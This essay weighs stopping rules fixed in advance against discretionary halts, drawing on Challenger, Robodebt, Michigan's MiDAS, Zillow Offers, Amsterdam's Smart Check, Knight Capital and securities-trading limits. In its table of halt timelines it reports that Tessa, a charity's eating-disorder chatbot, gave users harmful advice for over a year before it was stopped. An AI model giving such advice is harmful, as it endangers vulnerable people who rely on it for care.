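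In one case outside the laboratory, the Long Island Lighting Company set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for $70 million. According to *Vicarious entrapment*, it spent more than $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially. But writers on escalation choose such cases because they ended badly, and rarely count the projects that overran and then paid off.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different mechanism in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected that hot gas would never damage them. On the second flight, in 1981, gas ate about 1.3 millimetres into one ring. Engineers found in tests that a ring would still seal with 2.4 millimetres missing, and classed the damage as an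 acceptable risk. Vaughan describes a sequence that recurred over the following years: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review, a decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each safe return became evidence for the next review. She calls this the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analyses, rather than knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule, as the popular account has it. In 1981 the same people would probably have refused to fly with the damage they accepted in 1985, but they did not feel at any single review that they were making an excuse. When a standard moves only a little at each review, people don't notice a temptation that they could resist. A level fixed in advance would have shown how far the standard had moved.

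On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected that NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature and that the eve of a launch was the wrong time to invent one. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. If the engineers and NASA had agreed on that limit a year earlier, Mulloy would have had to argue for an exception, and the engineers would not have had to argue for a new rule overnight with incomplete data.

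One reply to premise 1 is that the people who choose the level have biases too. A team that believes in its product will set a critical level that it never expects to reach. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested this with senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. The executives strongly tended to continue, and better information did little to change this. Committing at launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves did not help much either. The remedies that worked best were committing at launch to a rule set for them and having a new person make the decision.

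Past mistakes may also distort the choice of critical level. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in two experiments that innovation managers' persistence with a project depended on whether their previous error had been to keep a failing project or to drop a promising one. A team that has just had an embarrassing false stop may therefore be the wrong one to revise the critical level.

Premise 1 still holds despite this objection if someone other than the system's owner sets the level. But a new decision-maker can also judge when to halt without a preset level, so the executives' results also support a discretionary halt if the right person makes the decision. An organisation could instead commit in advance to a review. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had participants make a specific plan to deliberate when they reached a critical point. In three experiments, two of them based on poker,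 such plans made people less likely to stick to a failing course. An organisation could similarly fix the date of the review and who conducts it, but leave the decision about halting to the review itself.

### Premise 2: foreseeing the reluctance

The philosopher Jon Elster took his model of self-binding from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his later pleas. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision in order to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. One of his further conditions is that the first decision must set up some causal process in the outside world, which rules out a private resolution.

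By this definition, a manager who writes "halt at 34 errors" in her notebook has not bound herself. She could do so by programming the system to shut down at 34 errors, or by giving the switch to a colleague in another department with instructions to ignore her objections.

People foresee their own weakness, but imperfectly. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), let executive students at MIT choose binding deadlines for three papers. Most chose earlier dates than they had to, although they earned no extra credit for submitting early and would lose marks for missing a deadline. Yet students whose teacher imposed evenly spaced deadlines got better grades. The executives' stopping rules were likewise less effective when self-imposed than when set by somebody else.

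Ulysses has to guard against a loss of reason, but the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a perfectly rational planner can need binding. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once houses stand there, defending them is the best policy. Builders foresee this and build anyway. Economists call the government's plan time-inconsistent, because it was the best plan when it was made but not when the time came to carry it out.

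A firm deciding whether to halt a system can face the same problem. Suppose an insurer rents claims software from a supplier. By spending €300,000 on testing, the supplier can cut the chance of a serious fault from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. If a fault appears, halting costs the insurer €5 million in backlogs and manual work, while carrying on costs it €3 million in compensation. A halt also costs the supplier €2 million in lost fees.

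The supplier will test if it expects a halt after any serious fault, because testing then reduces its expected loss from €800,000 to €200,000. If it expects the insurer to carry on, it gains nothing from testing, so it skips the tests and saves the €300,000. The insurer's expected cost depends on both what the supplier expects and what the insurer then does.

| Supplier expects | Insurer's response to a fault | Chance of a fault | Insurer's expected cost |
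|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | Halts | 10% | €0.5 million |
| No halt | Carries on | 40% | €1.2 million |
| A halt | Carries on | 10% | €0.3 million |
| No halt | Halts | 40% | €2.0 million |

Before signing the contract, the insurer would prefer to be bound to halt, which has an expected cost of €0.5 million. Once a fault has appeared, carrying on saves it €2 million, so an insurer free to choose will carry on. A supplier that understands this will not test, and the insurer then pays an expected €1.2 million. The insurer could do better than either by promising to halt and breaking the promise, but only until suppliers learn that it does this. The worst result comes from a binding rule that the supplier doesn't know about or believe. The example counts only the insurer's own costs. If the fault also did claimants €5 million of harm that the insurer did not compensate, halting would be better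 for everyone taken together, even after the fault had appeared.

The difficulty with premise 2 is that an organisation, unlike Ulysses, can usually release itself from a commitment. One it can rewrite at will may bind nobody, and in the example it leads back to the €1.2 million outcome. Elster came to doubt the comparison between individuals and institutions, accepting in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the makers of a constitution often aim to bind other people, and that a society has no outside party to hold it to its promises. In July 1985, after an O-ring in a nozzle joint had lost 4.3 millimetres and failed to seal, NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent flights until engineers had resolved the problem. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The AI developer Anthropic has likewise rewritten its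 commitment to pause.

An organisation can, however, make a rule slow and awkward to change without making change impossible. Kydland and Prescott recommended institutions that make it difficult and time-consuming to change a policy rule except in emergencies, and suggested a two-year delay before new rules took effect. A firm could let any manager tighten the critical level at once but require board approval and thirty days' notice to loosen it. Nobody could then loosen it in the week the system was about to cross it. Elster's point about binding others also applies, because a board that sets the level for its operating staff leaves the power to change it with people who have less to lose from a halt, provided that the board doesn't share the staff's incentives.

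### Premise 3: consistency

The main evidence for premise 3 comes from comparisons between experts and formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pools 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, such as diagnoses. Each study compared experts, who weighed information informally, with a mechanical method, which combined information by a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table. The mechanical method was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In most of the rest, the two were about equal. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) likewise concludes that mechanical methods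 almost always equal or outperform human judgement.

A formula may be more accurate than an expert because it is more consistent or because it uses better weights. Lewis Goldberg separated these explanations in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). He studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and used each clinician's judgements to fit a formula that imitated how that clinician usually weighed the scores. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since each formula's weights came from its clinician's own judgements, its advantage came from applying them the same way every time.

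An override, in which a person sees the formula's recommendation and departs from it, is closer to what happens under a stopping rule. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Their main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, because training was expensive and half of those who left had done so within 99 days.

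Across 445 managers, workers stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time for each additional standard deviation in their manager's rate of exceptions. If managers made exceptions because they had information the test missed, those who made more of them should have had better results. The test lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

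The researchers also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with applicants from the same pool whom managers had first passed over and hired later. The passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12 per cent longer. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work. In six firms that recorded output per hour, frequent exceptions brought no noticeable gain.

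The study was not an experiment. The researchers also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would appear to have made an exception. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error was less likely. They warn that managers' private knowledge may be worth more in skilled or complex work.

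Grove and his co-authors studied predictions about people, and the hiring study examined how people are selected, so neither concerns halting. Both deal with frequent, similar cases, which provide enough known outcomes to build and test a good formula. Halts are rare, and many critical levels have no record of outcomes to support them. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas engineers who run a system every day may know a great deal that its stopping measure leaves out. The finding that people weigh the same information differently on different days should apply to halting, but the finding that the formula is more accurate applies only where someone has tested the level against real faults. The hiring study gives the most reason to distrust frequent overrides by people with an interest in the result,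 and the least reason to distrust a rare override by someone with new information.

Arithmetic can show the harm that inconsistency alone would do. Take the weekly audit of 400 decisions described earlier, in which a sound system has an error rate of 5 per cent and a fault raises it to 8 per cent. Suppose a manager without a fixed threshold halts the system at 31 errors in half of the weeks, when she feels cautious, and at 37 in the other half, so that her average threshold is 34.

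| How the halt is decided | Average wait for a false stop | Weekly chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 34 errors | 483 weeks | 38% |
| At 31 or 37, depending on the week | about 170 weeks | about 40% |
| Always at 32 errors | about 150 weeks | 53% |

Compared with a steady level of 34, the manager's variation nearly triples the number of false stops and hardly improves her chance of catching the fault. A steady level of 32 would cause about as many false stops as she does but catch the fault in 53 per cent of weeks. She gains nothing from changing her mind because her changes are unrelated to the state of the system. If she were more cautious only in weeks when she had other signs of trouble, she could outperform both fixed levels.

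Applying a level consistently is no advantage if the level is wrong. If the organisation had chosen 38 errors, it would catch the fault in only 16 per cent of weeks and wait more than six weeks on average each time such a fault occurred. Variable judgement would sometimes halt the system sooner. The defence of the fixed level is that a steady error is easier to find and correct, because each fault adds to the record of how one known level performs, while a manager's shifting standard leaves no such record. This defence is weak for rare faults, because a system with one serious fault every two years has only five in a decade. An organisation can learn faster by replaying data from old faults or planting known errors in the audit, but such tests cover only the kinds of fault it has thought of.

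### Premise 4: speed

Premise 4 is a strong reason for a fixed level in some systems and almost irrelevant in others, depending on how much harm the system does while people confer. In the audit example, the fault produces 600 extra wrong decisions a week, or about seven in the two hours it might take to convene a meeting. A trading program losing €1 million a minute would lose €120 million in the same two hours. The American trading firm Knight Capital lost money even faster in 2012, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

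When harm spreads in seconds, only software can react in time, and software needs a condition on which to act. That condition might be a simple loss limit or a score from an AI monitor that has learned to recognise dangerous behaviour. Either way, somebody has to choose beforehand how high the loss or the score must be to trigger the halt. A critic can argue that even a fast system only requires someone with the authority to stop it quickly. A brokerage operator with that authority can stop a trading program because its purchases look wrong, without a preset number, but she has to be watching and has to reach a conclusion before the losses mount.

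The premise does not show that the fast response must be a complete halt. A program can suspend new orders or withdraw an agent's access within a second and leave people to decide the rest over the next hour. The premise also applies much more to the first decision than to the decision to restart, which people usually have time to consider.

### Premise 5: checking from outside

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules partly because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. A stopping point fixed in advance lets regulators, customers and boards of directors check a firm in the same way. If the firm promised to halt at 34 errors and an audit finds 36, they need only the audit and the firm's operating log to know whether it kept its promise. If it promised to "use good judgement", they have to decide what good judgement would have required, usually with less information than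 the firm had.

Explicit recommendations also make it possible to study judgement. Hoffman and colleagues could count exceptions only because the test had given every applicant a colour. Before the firms adopted it, they had no recommendation to compare with a manager's choice, and nobody could tell which managers' instincts were costing the firm money. An organisation with a stopping rule can similarly keep a list of overrides and check what followed each one.

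Critics of premise 5 can object that outsiders do review unstated judgements. Courts examine officials' reasons, and accident investigators reconstruct decisions from memos and interviews. A stated level may also be harder to check than it looks, because the firm normally collects the data, defines what counts as an error and chooses which decisions to audit. It can therefore report 33 errors where an independent auditor would find 40.

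These points limit the premise but don't refute it. A review of reasons is slow and usually begins after the harm, and the reviewers may still disagree about what a sensible person would have done. If the threshold is stated in advance, the dispute is only about whether the reported figure is accurate, which an independent auditor can test by rechecking a sample. For that, the firm has to give outsiders access to the individual decisions as well as the totals.

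Someone also has to read the records of waivers before the decision is made. NASA's procedures required Mulloy to record each waiver of the Challenger launch constraint, so the presidential commission that investigated the accident could list all six. It also found that the senior officials who approved the final launch had known about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The records could have prevented the launch only if someone with the authority to stop it had received them beforehand.

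## How systems without a stopping rule were halted

If the people in charge of systems do find reasons to keep them running, organisations that rely on judgement should tend to halt them late, and often only under outside pressure. Three studies broadly fit that prediction but cannot prove it. The studies do not record which organisations had a stopping rule, and nobody appears to have compared similar systems with and without one.

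### Who brings about a halt

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 public systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and then studied 12 cases in depth. Governments stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, and some may have involved no working system. Excluding those 18, governments stopped 72 per cent of the systems (31 of 43) after putting them into use.

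Of the 31 systems stopped while in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and some fell into both groups. The researchers also listed the factors behind all 61 decisions, an average of 2.4 per decision. Civil society criticism was a factor in 26 decisions, media investigations in 24, and legal action in 19, including nine city bans.

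The most common factor, however, was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. This contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, which is some evidence in favour of relying on judgement. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, and their review informed its decision to drop the program. But an agency facing criticism may find it easier to cite poor results than to admit that its critics were right, so the figure probably overstates how often officials acted unprompted.

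### Harmful systems that nobody stopped

Redden and colleagues collected only systems that governments had stopped or banned. Perez started from reported harms, so he could count the cases in which the system was not halted. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and had two language models from rival developers classify each one independently. Where the classifications differed, he used a procedure he had fixed beforehand to decide between them. After he removed incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained.

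In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Institutions stopped most of the other 241. Companies and other private bodies stopped 76, government agencies 58 and courts 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped the remaining 32.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 incidents. In 340, somebody had the means and the authority but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal or institutional authority to act was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126.

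A stopping rule is meant to prevent failures like the 340. It could help with the 506 only if it also gave someone the power to carry it out, and it could not help with the 126 until engineers had built a way to stop the system.

The 80 per cent figure probably makes human judgement look worse than it is. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. When a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop. A halt that prevents harm is also less likely to be recorded in the database, as when hospital staff switch off a faulty sepsis alert in time.

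The figures for what was missing are even less certain. The two models' answers matched in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority, which accounts for part of the 506. Where the harm was physical, authority was the missing element in only 20 per cent of cases.

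### How long a halt takes

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, built timelines for 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned. At least one organisation had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers divide the process into six phases:

- discovery, when outsiders learn that the system exists or does harm;
- diagnosis, when they gather evidence about it;
- dissemination, when they publicise their concerns;
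- dialogue, when the owner responds or refuses to;
- decision, when the owner or an authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system;
- death, when the owner removes it and deals with its past decisions, or fails to.

Phases can repeat, and some cases skip one or more. The time between them varies enormously, as three of the timelines show.

| System | From release to discovery | From discovery to halt |
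|---|---|---|
| Tessa, an American charity's chatbot for people with eating disorders | 15 months (February 2022 to May 2023) | 2 days after a user's post about harmful advice |
| Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot | 20 months (February 2017 to October 2018) | 20 months, when the city said the pilot had ended |
| Takaful, which selects families for cash aid in Jordan | 29 months (May 2019 to October 2021) | Still in use at the time of the study |

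Tessa's owner acted within two days of the post, but the chatbot had already been running for more than a year. Discretionary halts often depend on an outsider noticing a problem, which can take much longer than the decision to halt. A stopping rule with regular tests could shorten the wait if the tests covered the right fault, which for Tessa would have meant checking its replies for dieting advice.

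Publicity sped up some decisions. Oregon's human services department had for four years been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop using the tool. Consumer products were generally halted faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Cases that needed a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before the state settled a case over an algorithm that had cut home-care benefits.

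Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation and relied on public sources. They suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts influenced some decisions without appearing in the record. Their sample also leaves out organisations that found a fault early and halted the system without announcing it, so it cannot show how quickly judgement usually leads to a halt.

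### Robodebt

A threshold set in advance could have halted a system earlier only if somebody had chosen the right measure before knowing how the system would fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how difficult that can be. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services used the scheme to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. Software compared the income recipients had declared with their employers' tax records and sent recipients a request to explain any difference. If they didn't, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt.

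Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then claimed benefits while out of work until June. If her employer had reported the income against the whole year, the software would assign A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have been earning while on benefits, although the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview written by the royal commission that investigated the scheme. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department fully launched the online system in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By January 2017 the news was full of reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the commission concluded that the government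 should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then.

Instead, ministers defended it. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department corrected those cases and kept using the method. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. Two court challenges in 2019 led the government to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who also rejected the method. On November 19, 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts.

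The table sets four measures that the government had, or could have had, against invented critical levels.

| Measure | Reading | Invented critical level | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who responded in the 2015 pilots | About 40% | Below 60% | Yes, before launch |
| Share of people in the online system with debts based on averaging | 76% by January 27, 2017 | Above 25% | Yes, by that date at the latest |
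| Share of people asked to explain a difference who turned out to owe nothing | About 20% | Above 26%, the highest recent figure under the manual process | No |
| Complaints to the ombudsman about these debts, as a share of people sent debt notices | About 0.2% | Above 1% | No |

The response rate was the best early warning. If 60 per cent of people never made contact, software that calculated a debt whenever someone did not reply was bound to calculate many debts that way. But a low response rate does not by itself prove that the debts are wrong. An official in 2015 could have assumed that people who owed money were avoiding the letters.

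The obvious measure at the time seemed to be the 20 per cent figure, which critics called the scheme's error rate. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, rejected that description in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, pointing out that the old manual process had produced similar figures, from 17 per cent in 2007–08 to 25.5 per cent in 2009–10. An organisation that set its stopping threshold from past variation, as a control chart does, would have found nothing unusual. Yet the measure missed the main fault. People could lower their debt to zero only by responding, so someone who never saw the letter counted as a debtor.

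Complaints would have been no more reliable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 241 about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017, or roughly one for every 500 people sent a debt notice in 2016. The office later told parliament that the total had reached 331 by the end of March, so only about 90 came in February and March. Under a rule that allowed a restart once complaints fell, the scheme could have resumed with its central fault intact.

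Rechecking a random sample of debts against payslips would have given a better measure. Five people whose complaints Glenn describes had debts totalling A$16,211, which reassessment cut to A$1,210. As complainants they were not typical, but the department could not say what was typical because it had never modelled how many debts were too high. Glenn suggested testing a sizeable sample. He also concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound.

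A stopping rule could also have used an event instead of a number, such as a tribunal ruling that the method could not establish a debt. Such rulings existed by 2017, but the senior official in charge of internal reviews never read an important one from that year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a process for bringing significant rulings to senior officials and a body with power to audit automated decisions. None of its 57 recommendations sets a level at which a system must halt.

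A stopping threshold set in advance might not have halted Robodebt any sooner, so the three-year delay is weaker evidence against judgement than it appears. The commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Officials willing to do that might also have chosen a measure unlikely to trigger a halt, or overridden one that did. A fixed rule would have helped most if an outside body had held the data and had the power to enforce a halt.

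### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which, among other tasks, looked for people who had claimed benefits while working. Like Robodebt, it could spread an employer's earnings figure evenly over weeks in which a person had not worked. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. People then faced repayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Redden and colleagues observe that the accused had to prove their innocence.

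Claimants and their lawyers challenged the system in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. When it later reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that about 93 per cent were wrong.

The agency could have detected this by rechecking fraud findings and measuring the share that staff reversed. Suppose it had rechecked 100 findings in the first month and set a critical level of 20 per cent. If the error rate was already near 93 per cent, the first audit would have triggered a halt by the end of 2013, some twenty months before the agency acted. Even an audit of ten cases would have found about nine errors. Almost any critical level would have worked here if staff had checked a few cases by hand, whereas detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 per cent requires careful statistics.

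The fault was much harder to see in the agency's totals. Officials would have expected a system that detected fraud well to produce more fraud findings and penalties. People who never saw a questionnaire seldom appealed in time, which made the findings against them look correct. The agency also had no legal duty, like the one in the EU's AI Act, to suspend the system. The 93 per cent error rate comes from a review of the whole period, so the rate in the first months may have been different, but it would have had to be far lower to stay below a threshold of 20 per cent.

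### Zillow Offers

In the two welfare cases, wrongly accused people bore most of the harm. Zillow, an American property website, bore its own losses and halted much sooner. In 2018 it began buying homes directly from owners, making light repairs and reselling them. Software helped set each offer by forecasting what the home would sell for several months later. Zillow aimed to break even on each home before interest costs, give or take 2 per cent of the home's price.

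The business missed that range in the second quarter of 2021, when prices rose faster than forecast and it made a margin of nearly 6 per cent. Zillow then bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032. As price growth slowed, its forecasts became too high.

On October 18 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of repairs. On November 2 it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected further losses of $240 million to $265 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

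The gap between forecast and actual sale prices was the measure available early. It would have crossed a threshold of 2 per cent in either direction, taken from Zillow's own target, by the end of June, before the company bought the 9,680 homes. But the June error had made the company money, and a manager would have found it hard to argue for halting a business because it was too profitable. Most firms would have written a rule that applied only to losses. Such a rule would have triggered a halt months later, because Zillow could not know its loss on a home until it had sold it.

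List prices would have given an earlier sign of losses. Analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc examined 650 of Zillow's homes that autumn and found about two-thirds listed for less than the company had paid. Zillow set those prices itself, so it could have tracked that share every week, but it would still have had to decide whether a high share was due to faulty forecasts or bad luck with one batch of homes.

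The closure is also evidence that judgement can work. Zillow went from a pause to a permanent withdrawal in about two weeks, and it considered the size of its possible losses as well as the latest forecast error. Its rival Opendoor kept buying and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market turned. The two companies differed in other ways, so Opendoor's loss does not prove that Zillow was right to leave, but it makes it less likely that the closure was a false stop.

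### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, its welfare software, at the pilot stage. The software selected the benefit applications that it predicted were most likely to contain errors, for staff to investigate. The city tested an early version for bias and found that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Developers adjusted the training data to reduce the gap, and in 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications.

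In the pilot, the model showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

The city had run bias tests on the earlier version, so it knew before the pilot much of what it would measure. It is unclear whether it had also written down how large a gap, or how poor a result, would end the project. If it had not, the halt was discretionary, though based on planned measurements. This resembles the commitment to a review discussed earlier.

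A short pilot also makes stopping the default, because officials who want to continue have to make a case for expanding the system. In Michigan and Australia, somebody had to make a case for stopping a system that thousands of decisions already depended on. A pilot loses this protection if nobody enforces its end date. Oregon's pilot ran for four years and Pittsburgh's for more than three, and both stopped only after public criticism.

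## Automatic halts in securities trading

In the welfare and housing cases, people decided when to stop. Securities markets have the longest record of halts that software carries out without anyone deciding at the time. Trading firms set limits that block their own programs' orders, and exchanges operate circuit breakers, which suspend trading across the whole market once share prices fall by a set percentage. These safeguards have sometimes failed. One firm's limits were not connected to anything that could block its orders, and one national circuit breaker was in force for only four trading days.

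### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the market and lost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

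The program was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to different exchanges. Its code still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own automatic stop, a counter that stopped it from sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

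In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading opened at 9:30, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the missed server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete.

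Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened, but Knight's main monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account in which the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had attached no action to it, so nothing happened when the total passed it. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had programmed some of its strategies to shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

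Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. Staff could see that something was wrong but took 45 minutes to stop the orders. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The SEC concluded that these employees had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

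### What a limit would have prevented

Knight built up $6.65 billion in unintended positions, an average of about $148 million a minute, and eventually lost about 7 per cent of that sum. The table applies these two averages to limits that Knight could have connected to the router.

| Limit on unintended positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
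| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No working limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The positions probably did not grow at a steady rate, so the times are only a guide, but even a very generous limit would have prevented most of the loss. The tightest limit, $2 million, was on an account that temporarily held several other kinds of position, so ordinary business could have crossed it, and a needless halt would have cut off many customers. A $100 million limit would have made needless halts much less likely and held the loss to about $7.5 million, the amount Knight had lost in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data.

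A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight did limit order prices to within 9.5 per cent of the best quoted price, but this limit did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The total was abnormal, with each customer order producing about 19,000 trades on average. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed this almost at once.

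No limit could have repaired the router. Staff would still have had to find the missed server, and their attempt to fix the fault spread it to the other seven. If they had restarted the router after that attempt, it would have hit the limit again, probably sooner. The only chance to avoid the loss altogether was before the market opened, when the 97 emails arrived. A rule that kept the router offline until someone had explained the error would have cost Knight very little at that hour, but the firm would have had to recognise beforehand that this message mattered.

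### The rules for trading firms

Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC had adopted the rule, 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and it was already in force when Knight's router failed.

The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or give their customers direct access to one. These brokers must have automatic controls that block an order if it would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance. The controls must also block orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule sets no figures, so each firm chooses its own. The firm must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

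These reviews did not prevent the failure at Knight. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, five months before the failure, the chief executive signed a certificate that mistakenly stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He did not notice the error.

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more specific about the types of limit, though it also leaves the figures to firms. Besides the limit on repeated trades described earlier, a firm must have price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximum values and volumes for each order. It must also cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. The trader in charge and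 a risk control team independent of that trader must both watch the algorithm in real time.

RTS 6 combines these automatic limits with the kill functionality described earlier, which lets people cancel any or all of the firm's open orders. To cancel only some of them, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw the orders. At Knight, kill functionality might have ended the trading within the first few minutes, but only if someone had been willing to use it before finding the cause.

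### Soft and hard limits

A soft limit warns a trader, who can release the order anyway, while a hard limit blocks the order and the trader cannot override it. These limits correspond to a warning level and a critical level, except that crossing either one normally stops a single order instead of the whole system.

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says firms must have hard limits and strongly recommends soft ones at lower values. A limit that the trading desk can override does not count as hard. Traders should not be able to get round a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Changing a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has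 authorised it.

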